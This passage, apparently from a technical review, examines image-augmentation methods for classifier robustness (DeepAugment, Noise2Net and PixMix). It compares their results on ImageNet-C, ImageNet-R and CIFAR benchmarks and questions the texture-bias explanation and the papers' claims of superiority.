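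Each of the two networks processes the whole ImageNet training set once, producing a distorted copy of about 1.28 million images. The classifier then trains on the copies and the originals together, without AugMix's consistency loss. It sees the same copies in every epoch, whereas AugMix makes new ones each time. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the distortions, and they take the results as evidence that a diverse mixture of operations can work without careful selection.

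### Noise2Net

DeepAugment saves its images in advance because EDSR and CAE have to process them one at a time. If a whole batch went through the same altered network, every image in it would receive the same distortion. Noise2Net, a variant of DeepAugment, avoids this problem and distorts images during training. It uses an untrained network with random weights, made of four blocks in a row:

$$\mathrm{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f_{\Theta}(x)$$

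Here $x$ is the block's input, $f_\Theta$ is a small convolutional module with random weights $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the distortion. The program draws $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0.375 and 0.75. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the image would pass through unchanged, and at higher values the term $x$ still keeps the original image in the output.

Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch, and new filter sizes and spacings for every epoch. To distort each image differently, it stacks the whole batch into one input and uses grouped convolutions, which apply separate filters to separate sets of channels. For example, five colour images have 15 channels, so a convolution with five groups applies a different random filter to each image's three channels.

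### The texture-bias hypothesis and ImageNet-R

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and co-authors proposed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, such as fur or feathers, whereas people rely mainly on shape. They tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) report a shape bias of 0.96 for people and 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

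Renditions are another way to test the hypothesis. A plush flamingo has roughly the shape of a flamingo but no feathers, so a network that relies on feathers should fail to recognize it. ImageNet is a suitable training set for this test because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Some renditions got in anyway, especially in classes such as triceratops.

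To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers picked out the true renditions, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed images that fitted more than one class. The researchers also added line drawings from an existing dataset. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers chose classes with many renditions, such as strawberry rather than radiator. They used a subset partly so that annotators would not have to distinguish drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers.

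However, renditions change more than texture. A cartoon may also exaggerate an animal's proportions, change its colours and leave out the background, so poor results on ImageNet-R are consistent with texture bias but do not prove it.

### Results on renditions and corruptions

An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. The table compares these error rates with those of other networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

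| Network and training | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| with speckle noise | 62.1% | 68.3% |
| with style transfer | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| with AugMix | 58.9% | 65.3% |
| with DeepAugment | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7% | 69.3% |

DeepAugment lowers the rendition error by 6.1 points, the best result for a single method on ResNet-50. Style transfer, AugMix and the larger ResNet-152 come within about a point of that result. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labeled images as the usual training set, lowers the error by only 1.1 points.

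Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains, but the network still mislabels more than half of the renditions. On ImageNet-C, the better method depends on the corruption. DeepAugment lowers the corruption error on Gaussian noise from 80% to 49%, while AugMix lowers it only to 67%. On zoom blur, AugMix does better, with an error of 64% compared with 76% for DeepAugment. The combination beats either method alone on every corruption except brightness, and its clean error is close to the baseline's.

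Hendrycks and colleagues state that DeepAugment's operations do not overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. This is harder to guarantee than for AugMix, whose designers could leave noise and blur off its list of operations, because a randomly altered network may blur an image or make it grainy without being programmed to.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested published ResNet-50 weights on ImageNet-C, including its four extra corruptions, and on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment raised plain accuracy by 13.3 points on ImageNet-C, from 41.1% to 54.4%, and by 8.7 points on ImageNet-C-bar, from 39.7% to 48.4%. It clearly helps with less familiar corruptions too, but ImageNet-C probably overstates the benefit, as it does for AugMix.

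### Comparing the image-to-image networks

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with each source of distorted images separately. They report ImageNet-C results only for EDSR and CAE.

| Source of the distorted images | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| EDSR | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| CAE | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| EDSR and CAE (standard DeepAugment) | 57.8% | 60.4% |
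| Noise2Net | 57.6% | not reported |
| EDSR, CAE and Noise2Net | 56.0% | not reported |

EDSR helps more with corruptions, and CAE helps more with renditions. EDSR's largest advantage is on pixelation, where its corruption error is 46% against 63% for CAE. CAE does not help with JPEG compression, even though it is a compression model. Using both networks gives better results than using either alone, but it also gives the classifier an additional copy of the dataset, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra data from that of greater variety.

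Noise2Net, whose weights are untrained, does about as well on renditions as EDSR and CAE together. So this gain doesn't seem to require what EDSR and CAE learned about images. Varied random filtering that leaves the object recognizable may be enough.

### Whether texture explains the gains

Hendrycks and colleagues say their results support the texture-bias hypothesis. Ordinary networks do badly on renditions, which have unusual textures, and augmentations that distort textures recover some of the lost accuracy. They acknowledge that texture bias is only part of the problem, because the same augmentations hardly helped with photographs of French storefronts.

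Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements allow a more direct check. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, including the following six:

| Training method | Shape bias | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 36.2% |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 41.0% |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 42.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 46.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet only | 0.81 | 40.2% |
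| Modern general-purpose recipe | 0.19 | 43.0% |

Shape bias and rendition accuracy rise together in the first four rows, as the hypothesis predicts. The network trained only on stylized images has by far the highest shape bias but lower rendition accuracy than DeepAugment. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks, because that network is also much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, with 60.2% accuracy against 76.2% for the standard network. It still classifies renditions more accurately than the standard network does.

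The modern recipe from timm, a widely used library of image models, is a clearer counterexample. It produces a network with slightly less shape bias than the standard one but higher accuracy on renditions than DeepAugment alone. The network's clean accuracy is also higher, so better general training can improve performance on renditions without making a network rely more on shape. Across all 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that no single bias they measured was enough to explain generalization.

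The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix kept 9% of its clean accuracy on images stripped of their low frequencies, compared with 1% for the standard network. On images stripped of their high frequencies, it kept 84%, compared with 63%. The combined network therefore does not simply ignore fine detail, and it appears to have learned to use a wider range of cues.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape bias from that of varied styles. They trained a small ResNet on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and on edge maps, which show outlines without texture. Adding the edge maps increased the network's shape bias but did not consistently improve its accuracy on corrupted images. Training on stylized images increased both. Blending photographs with stylized edge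 maps gave the greatest robustness, even though it restored the texture and strongly reduced the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make the network robust and that shape bias is only a by-product. They tested corruptions rather than renditions, but the success of Noise2Net fits their explanation.

The more recent *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the texture bias itself. It points out that the textures in cue-conflict images also carry colour and parts of outlines, and fill the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs instead of setting two cues against each other. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a grid of 36 patches and shuffled them, which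 destroys local shape, it kept 28%, whereas people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% on the shuffled images.

These results suggest that older networks depended heavily on local shape, the form of small parts such as an ear or a wheel. The evidence against texture bias is less conclusive, because the smoothing removed only about half of the texture by the paper's measures. Burgert and colleagues did not test DeepAugment. DeepAugment probably makes networks depend less on some local features that renditions lack, but it is no longer safe to assume those features are textures.

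### The claim to beat 1,000 times more labeled data

*The Many Faces of Robustness* states in its abstract that the new augmentation method outperforms models pretrained with 1,000 times more labeled data. The comparison is with a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. Other researchers had pretrained it on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and it was then trained further on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet alone, with DeepAugment and AugMix.

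| Training of the ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Instagram pretraining | 51.7% | 24.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5% | 47.9% |

The claim holds on ImageNet-C, where the augmented network has a lower corruption error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except fog and brightness. The result depends on using AugMix as well as DeepAugment, and on using the same architecture for both networks. A ResNet-50 trained with both augmentations has an mCE of 53.6%, slightly worse than the pretrained ResNeXt-101.

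The claim fails on ImageNet-R, where the pretrained network makes about half as many errors as the augmented one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not be a real distribution shift for a network pretrained on its images. They could not check this without access to the images. They offer ImageNet-21K as a more controlled comparison, and pretraining on it hardly helped. But that dataset is about a hundred times smaller than the Instagram collection, and they used it with the smaller ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the Instagram network's advantage comes from renditions and how much from scale.

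Later work makes their explanation more plausible. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, on web images with the renditions removed, and compared it with versions trained on equally large datasets that included renditions. The models trained without renditions did much worse on them at every scale tested. The same is likely true of the Instagram network, though nobody has run this experiment on it.

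Renditions cannot explain every advantage of pretraining. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that are hard for ResNet-50 to classify. The pretrained ResNeXt-101 has an accuracy of 45.4% on them, against 11.5% with DeepAugment and AugMix and 10.2% with neither. Similarly, on *ImageNet-D* (2024), a benchmark of images generated by diffusion models, AugMix and DeepAugment did no better than ordinary training and sometimes did worse, while pretraining on a large dataset improved the results of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

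## PixMix: mixing photographs with fractals and feature visualizations

PixMix blends training photographs with pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as fractals, whereas AugMix and DeepAugment only distort the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues designed PixMix to improve robustness, calibration and anomaly detection together, because earlier methods often improved one but worsened another.

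### The picture set

The set contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole at ever smaller scales, as in a fern. The researchers downloaded the fractals from curated collections on DeviantArt, a website for artists, because generating diverse fractals is a research project in itself. A feature visualization is an image optimized to make a chosen neuron in a trained network respond as strongly as possible. The researchers took these from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection, using neurons in the first layers of several convolutional networks. These neurons typically respond to edges, stripes and small colour patterns, so the images look more like textures than objects.

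When PixMix mixes a photograph of a bird with a fractal, the resulting image keeps the label "bird". Unlike Mixup, PixMix therefore doesn't need mixed labels, and the classifier is trained with the ordinary classification loss.

### Following one image through the code

For each photograph, PixMix does the following:

1. With a probability of one half, apply one random operation, such as rotation or posterizing. Otherwise leave the photograph as it is.
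2. Draw the number of mixing rounds, from 0 to $k$, with equal probability. With the default $k = 4$, the average is two.
3. In each round, choose either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the set, with equal probability. Blend it into the current image by addition or multiplication, also with equal probability.

The formulas appear in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.pixmix*, which adapts the original program for a software library. Let $x$ be a pixel of the current image and $y$ the matching pixel of the image to be mixed in, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The new value is

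$$x_{\text{add}} = \frac{a(2x-1) + b(2y-1) + 1}{2}, \qquad x_{\text{mult}} = \frac{(2x)^a\,(2y)^b}{2}$$

In half of the rounds, $a$ comes from a Beta($\beta$, 1) distribution and $b$ from Beta(1, $\beta$). With $\beta = 3$, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the current image usually gets more weight. In the other half, $a$ averages 1.25 and $b$ averages −0.25, which strengthens the current image and subtracts the other one. The PixMix paper calls these blends conic combinations, whose weights need not add up to 1 but can't be negative, so the term doesn't fit the blends where $b$ is negative.

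Suppose the photograph shows a bird, and the program leaves it unaltered in step 1 and randomly chooses two rounds of mixing. One pixel on the wing has a value of 0.7.

- The first round adds a fractal, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$. The fractal's pixel is dark, at 0.2. The result is (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.6) + 1) / 2 = 0.57.
- The second round multiplies by a rotated copy of the photograph, with $a = 1.2$ and $b = -0.2$. The rotation has moved bright sky, at 0.9, to this position. The result is 1.14<sup>1.2</sup> × 1.8<sup>−0.2</sup> / 2, or about 0.52.

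The program clips values to the range from 0 to 1. With these probabilities, 10% of photographs remain unchanged and about 39% receive no fractal or visualization.

The exact settings matter little. When Hendrycks and colleagues varied $k$ from 2 to 4 and $\beta$ from 3 to 5, the error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 30.5% and 31.6%.

### Entropy and structural complexity

In an early workshop version, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that older augmentations add entropy to the training images but little structural complexity. Entropy measures unpredictability, so it is highest when an image's pixels are random and independent of one another. Structural complexity measures organization, and an image of random pixels has very little of it.

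The fractal dimension is a popular measure of structural complexity that captures how quickly detail accumulates on a closer look. For a shape made of $N$ copies of itself, each smaller by a factor of $s$, it equals $\ln N / \ln s$. A line consists of two half-size copies of itself and a filled square consists of four, so their dimensions are 1 and 2. The Koch curve, a jagged outline like the edge of a snowflake, consists of four copies at a third of the size, so its dimension is $\ln 4 / \ln 3$, or about 1.26.

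If the pictures help because of their structure, fractals should work better than less organized pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by changing the picture set and keeping the pipeline the same. The table also includes two variants of the pipeline. Adversarial error is measured under adversarial attack, and calibration error is measured on corrupted images. Lower is better for every measure except AUROC.

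| Pictures mixed in | Clean error | CIFAR-100-C error | Adversarial error | Calibration error | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no PixMix | 21.3% | 50.0% | 96.8% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
| Only altered copies of the photograph | 19.9% | 34.1% | 96.7% | 15.5% | 86.5% |
| Dead Leaves (overlapping squares) | 21.3% | 36.2% | 94.1% | 15.8% | 81.8% |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 20.7% | 36.1% | 94.4% | 15.9% | 85.8% |
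| Output of an untrained image generator | 20.4% | 37.3% | 97.0% | 14.9% | 83.7% |
| FractalDB (black-and-white fractals) | 20.3% | 33.9% | 98.2% | 12.0% | 82.5% |
| Real photographs from the web | 19.6% | 34.5% | 94.7% | 12.9% | 86.2% |
| Fractals | 20.3% | 32.3% | 95.5% | 8.7% | 88.9% |
| Feature visualizations | 21.5% | 30.3% | 91.5% | 9.9% | 88.1% |
| Fractals and visualizations (default) | 20.3% | 30.5% | 92.9% | 8.1% | 89.3% |
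| Default set, without copies of the photograph | 20.6% | 31.1% | 94.2% | 6.0% | 89.7% |

Curated fractals do better than shaped noise on every measure except adversarial error, with roughly half the calibration error. Among the picture sets, visualizations give the lowest corruption and adversarial errors and the most stable predictions, with a flip rate of 5.4% compared with at least 6.3% for the five older sets. The default combination gives the lowest calibration error, 8.1%, and the highest AUROC. Real photographs give the lowest clean error, 19.6%, while visualizations alone give slightly higher clean error than standard training.

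The FractalDB results show that fractal structure alone is not enough. Mixing in FractalDB images raises adversarial error above that of standard training and is worse for anomaly detection than mixing in real photographs. Unlike the DeviantArt images, they have no colour and were not selected by people, and either difference could matter as much as fractal structure. The ablation also doesn't test pure noise or score each set's complexity, so it cannot show that robustness rises with complexity.

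The visualizations may have an advantage partly because they resemble the test corruptions, as pictures full of fine detail may act somewhat like noise. *MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) lists errors for each corruption in CIFAR-100-C. Replacing fractals with visualizations lowers the error on Gaussian noise from 43.4% to 31.2%, on shot noise from 36.7% to 28.6% and on frosted glass from 60.4% to 45.8%. These three corruptions account for nearly four fifths of the visualizations' overall advantage, while the errors on fog, brightness and contrast hardly change.

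Matsuo and colleagues also replaced the picture set with moiré patterns, the interference fringes that appear when sets of rings overlap. Their program draws one to three patterns of concentric circles in shades of grey. With these pictures, PixMix had an error of 30.9% on CIFAR-100-C, lower than with fractals and close to the 30.3% with visualizations. Simple formulas can therefore match curated art on corruptions, but visualizations still did better on adversarial images. Using formulas also avoids the copyright on some DeviantArt pictures.

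### How much the pictures contribute

Most of PixMix's gain in corruption robustness does not require the fractals and feature visualizations. Mixing a photograph only with altered copies of itself lowers the error on CIFAR-100-C from 50.0% to 34.1%, a drop of 15.9 points compared with 19.5 for the full method. It also gives a slightly lower clean error than the full method. Its main losses are in calibration, where its error is 15.5% against 8.1% for the full method, and in adversarial robustness, where it keeps only 0.1 points of the gain.

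Mixing only with pictures from the set, never with copies of the photograph, worsens the CIFAR-100-C result by only 0.6 points. Predictions become less stable, with the flip rate rising from 5.7% to 6.2%, and the adversarial error increases by 1.3 points. Calibration and anomaly detection improve slightly. Copies and pictures are thus largely interchangeable for corruption robustness, but the pictures matter more for the other measures.

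Of the pictures tested in the ablation, Dead Leaves, shaped noise and the untrained generator's images give higher corruption errors than using no pictures, and real photographs give about the same error. Only the curated fractals and the feature visualizations clearly lower it. This supports PixMix's choice of pictures, although the reason they work remains uncertain.

The choice of picture set matters less in a pipeline with more kinds of augmentation. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines PixMix-style blending with pasted patches and AugMix-style chains. Its error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 28.4% and 29.2% across six picture sets, including FractalDB, Dead Leaves and PixMix's own, while the spread with PixMix's pipeline was seven points.

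Another concern is that feature visualizations, which come from trained networks, could pass on what those networks learned (knowledge distillation). Hendrycks and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by using only visualizations from a ResNet trained on ImageNet. This was the same kind of network and data as in the experiment, so distillation should have added little. The mCE was 64.3%, compared with 65.8% for the default set and 68.2% for fractals alone, so distillation from better networks is unlikely to explain the improvement over fractals alone. The default set was still the best of the three on calibration and anomaly detection.

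The last variant computed new visualizations from the network as it trained. It was much slower and had a slightly higher corruption error, 31.4%, but its adversarial error of 90.6% was the lowest of all.

### The comparison experiments

On CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-4 Wide ResNet, with 40 layers and four times the usual width, for 100 epochs. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, because strongly augmented networks may take longer to converge. The ImageNet baseline has the same clean error, 23.9%, as the ordinary ResNet-50 in earlier papers, so it may be the pretrained network without the extra epochs. If so, longer training explains some of the gain over the baseline.

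It matters more that the researchers ran AugMix without its consistency loss, which they left out because it requires extra memory. This makes the methods' computing requirements more equal and isolates the effect of the images. But the loss is part of AugMix as published, so outperforming this version does not show that PixMix outperforms the full method.

The difference is large. In the original AugMix experiments, AugMix lowered the ImageNet-C mCE by 12.2 points from its baseline, almost the same as PixMix's 12.4-point reduction from its own. AugMix's flip rate on ImageNet-P in those experiments was 37.4% with the loss. The PixMix paper reports 52.7% for AugMix without the loss and 51.1% for PixMix. Because the training schedules differ, these figures don't show which method is better, but PixMix's lead in prediction stability would probably disappear against AugMix with the loss.

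PixMix also seems to have had an advantage in its image operations. The list of original operations in pytorch-ood includes contrast and brightness, two ImageNet-C corruptions that AugMix avoids. The paper describes the augmentations as not overlapping with the test, but its training commands, in Hendrycks and colleagues' code repository, include an "all-ops" setting that apparently turns on the full list. The direct effect is probably small. If PixMix only matched AugMix's scores on contrast and brightness in the same table, its mCE would rise by about half a point.

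### Results on corruptions and renditions

PixMix has the lowest corruption error in all the paper's main comparisons. The table gives plain error rates except for ImageNet-C, where it gives the mCE. The AugMix row is for training without the consistency loss.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.4% | 50.0% | 78.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
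| Cutout | 25.9% | 51.5% | 76.9% | 60.2% | 64.8% |
| Mixup | 21.0% | 48.0% | 72.7% | 55.0% | 62.3% |
| CutMix | 26.5% | 51.5% | 77.8% | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| AutoAugment | 22.2% | 47.0% | 73.8% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| AugMix | 12.4% | 35.4% | 71.0% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet (SIN) | not tested | not tested | 70.9% | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 30.5% | 65.8% | 44.3% | 60.1% |

Huang and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR results on four network designs with three random seeds each. On CIFAR-100-C, PixMix's average error was 30.3%, against 33.4% for AugMix and 50.0% for the baseline, and PixMix beat AugMix on every design. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet, after 180 epochs of training, mCE was 65.4% for PixMix and 68.5% for AugMix.

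The improvement on ImageNet-C is very uneven. These are the corruption errors, each relative to AlexNet's:

| Corruption | Baseline | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78% | 69% | 53% |
| Shot noise | 80% | 70% | 52% |
| Impulse noise | 80% | 70% | 51% |
| Defocus blur | 79% | 72% | 73% |
| Frosted glass blur | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Zoom blur | 80% | 71% | 77% |
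| Snow | 80% | 73% | 62% |
| Frost | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Fog | 69% | 58% | 58% |
| Brightness | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| Contrast | 75% | 59% | 53% |
| Elastic stretching | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Pixelation | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| JPEG compression | 78% | 72% | 70% |

PixMix improves performance by an average of 27 points on noise but by fewer than 4 on blur. The three kinds of noise account for 44% of the total gain, although they are a fifth of the corruptions. On motion and zoom blur, AugMix does better than PixMix even without its consistency loss. This pattern makes sense because blending a detailed picture into a photograph adds fine detail, as noise does, whereas blur removes it. AugMix overlays shifted copies of the photograph, which is closer to motion blur.

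ImageNet-C-bar was meant to contain unfamiliar corruptions, but PixMix gains most on three that overlay a pattern on the photograph, much as PixMix itself overlays pictures. The error falls from 86% to 48% on concentric waves, from 80% to 47% on single-frequency waves and from 77% to 48% on cloud-like plasma patterns. It falls only from 48% to 44% on refraction, which bends the image as water does. The 16.7-point average gain is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions than it would be for a method that doesn't overlay pictures.

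PixMix lowers error on renditions by only 3.7 points, to 60.1%. SIN does better, at 58.5%, but it trains on repainted images and raises error on clean images.

In the PixMix paper's separate comparison of noise-based methods, using only DeepAugment's EDSR network gives an mCE of 65.4%, slightly lower than PixMix's. Noise2Net has a rendition error of 57.6%. The ImageNet comparison omits the full DeepAugment method, which had earlier lowered mCE by 16.3 points from its own baseline. PixMix was therefore not clearly the most robust method of its time, and the stronger argument for it is the number of measures it improves.

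### The claim of a near-Pareto improvement

Hendrycks and colleagues call PixMix near Pareto-optimal because it usually ranks first and occasionally second. A method is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

Under the strict definition, leading on any one of the dozen measures is enough to make a method fully Pareto-optimal. In the main ImageNet comparison, PixMix qualifies because it has the lowest mCE, but so do SIN, which has the lowest rendition error, and AutoAugment, which has the lowest clean error.

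Beating standard training on every measure is more informative, and PixMix does so on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the paper's own ImageNet results, AutoAugment and AugMix also beat this baseline on every measure listed. This contradicts the paper's claims that PixMix is the first augmentation method to do so and that the others fall below the baseline on some measures. AugMix also beats the baseline on every measure on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 it falls short only in anomaly detection. PixMix differs from these methods in improving every measure on all three datasets, usually by a larger margin than they do.

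"Every measure" also leaves out adversarial attacks on ImageNet, where all the tested methods fell to zero accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PixMix lowers the adversarial error only from 96.8% to 92.9%.

Later methods keep the fractals but change how they blend them into the image. *DiffuseMix* (2024) combines 100 fractals with images from a generative model, and reports better results than PixMix on four of five measures for CIFAR-100, with comparable anomaly detection. In *S^2-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier fractal methods disrupt essential image content and harm robustness. Their method blends fractals at 20% strength only into patches that contain salient parts of the image, then enlarges those patches and blends them with the whole photograph. On average, the fractal makes up about 10% of the result. Less intrusive blending may well be better, but the claim that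 fractals harm robustness is hard to reconcile with PixMix's results on corrupted images.

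## Effects on accuracy for ordinary images

AugMix and PixMix usually make a classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs, while DeepAugment improves accuracy on some datasets and lowers it on others. Other robustness methods have often reduced it. In the DeepAugment paper, for example, adversarial training raises ResNet-50's clean error on ImageNet from 23.9% to 46.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in the PixMix paper that practitioners may refuse a method that markedly reduces performance in ideal conditions, so a method that leaves clean accuracy unchanged has an advantage over one that lowers it.

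### Clean error with and without each method

The table compares each clean result from the AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix papers with ordinary training in the same paper. "No loss" means AugMix without its consistency loss. The storefront photographs come from Google Street View, and the task is to name the kind of business, such as a bakery or a gas station.

| Method | Test set | Network | Ordinary training | With the method | Change | Paper |
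|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | All Convolutional Network | 6.1% | 6.5% | +0.4 | AugMix |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5.8% | 4.9% | −0.9 | AugMix |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 40-2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | −0.3 | AugMix |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt-29 | 4.3% | 4.2% | −0.1 | AugMix |
| AugMix | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 22.4% | −1.5 | AugMix |
| AugMix | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 22.5% | −1.4 | DeepAugment |
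| AugMix | Storefronts | ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 26.6% | −0.6 | DeepAugment |
| AugMix, no loss | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 40-4 | 4.4% | 4.3% | −0.1 | PixMix |
| AugMix, no loss | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 40-4 | 21.3% | 20.6% | −0.7 | PixMix |
| AugMix, no loss | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 22.8% | −1.1 | PixMix |
| DeepAugment | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 23.3% | −0.6 | DeepAugment |
| DeepAugment | Storefronts | ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 30.5% | +3.3 | DeepAugment |
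| DeepAugment and AugMix | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 24.2% | +0.3 | DeepAugment |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | ImageNet | ResNeXt-101 | 20.7% | 20.1% | −0.6 | DeepAugment |
| PixMix | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 40-4 | 4.4% | 4.2% | −0.2 | PixMix |
| PixMix | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 40-4 | 21.3% | 20.3% | −1.0 | PixMix |
| PixMix | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 22.6% | −1.3 | PixMix |

Clean error falls in 14 of the 17 comparisons and rises in the other three. AugMix lowers it in nine of ten comparisons and PixMix in all three. DeepAugment lowers it in one comparison and raises it in another, as does DeepAugment combined with AugMix.

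This count makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. All three papers report an ImageNet error of 23.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so they probably used the same network or the same training recipe. If that baseline was a little worse than it could have been, every method would look better by the same amount.

The DeepAugment paper also tests its ImageNet networks on only the 200 classes that appear in ImageNet-R. ResNet-50's error on these classes falls from 7.9% to 7.5% with DeepAugment and to 7.1% with AugMix, but rises to 8.0% with both. For ResNeXt-101, the combination lowers error from 6.2% to 6.1%. These changes are in the same direction as those for all 1,000 classes, but they add little new evidence because they come from the same networks.

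Clean error differs slightly among the parts and variants of DeepAugment. On the full ImageNet test, it is 23.5% with the super-resolution network EDSR alone and 23.2% with the compression network CAE alone. Noise2Net, the variant with random weights, has an error of 22.7% in the PixMix paper. Its error on the 200 classes, 7.2%, is also lower than standard DeepAugment's. Its distortions keep changing during training, which makes them harder to memorize than DeepAugment's saved copies.

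DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs, doesn't appear in the table because one image can have several correct labels. Its score is mean average precision, where higher is better. DeepAugment raises the score on ordinary test images from 77.6 to 79.7, and AugMix raises it to 80.4.

Two other robustness methods clearly reduce accuracy. Stylized ImageNet (SIN) raises ResNet-50's ImageNet error to 27.2% in the AugMix paper and to 25.4% in the two later papers. Adding AugMix to SIN lowers the 27.2% to 25.2%, still worse than ordinary training. Adversarial training raises the average CIFAR-10 error of the four networks in the AugMix paper from 5.4% to 17.3%.

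AugMix and PixMix improve clean accuracy about as much as other modest changes to an older network do. In the DeepAugment paper, pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K lowers its clean error to 22.4%, about as far as AugMix does. The larger ResNet-152 reaches 21.7% without any special augmentation. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowers ResNeXt-101's error by 2.9 points, while DeepAugment and AugMix together lower it by 0.6.

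### Whether the gain comes from robustness

In the PixMix paper, the methods that cope best with corruptions are not the ones that improve clean accuracy most. This suggests that robustness does not cause the improvement on ordinary photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
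| CutMix | 4.0% | 20.3% | 22.9% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 19.6% | 22.4% |
| AugMix, no loss | 4.3% | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.6% | 21.9% | not tested |
| SIN | not tested | not tested | 25.4% |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 20.3% | 22.6% |

AutoAugment, which uses a search to find augmentations that give high accuracy, has a lower clean error than PixMix on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Cutout improves clean accuracy more than PixMix on both CIFAR datasets and equals it on ImageNet. However, Cutout slightly raises the error on CIFAR-100-C, while PixMix lowers it by 19.5 points.

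In the AugMix paper, clean error on CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks, is 4.9% with Cutout, 5.0% with CutMix or AutoAugment, 5.1% with AugMix and 5.2% with Mixup. AugMix's clean error is therefore similar to that of the other methods, but its error on corrupted images is about half theirs. On ImageNet, clean error is 22.4% with AugMix and 22.8% with AutoAugment, but AutoAugment ran there without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions, which may have lowered its accuracy.

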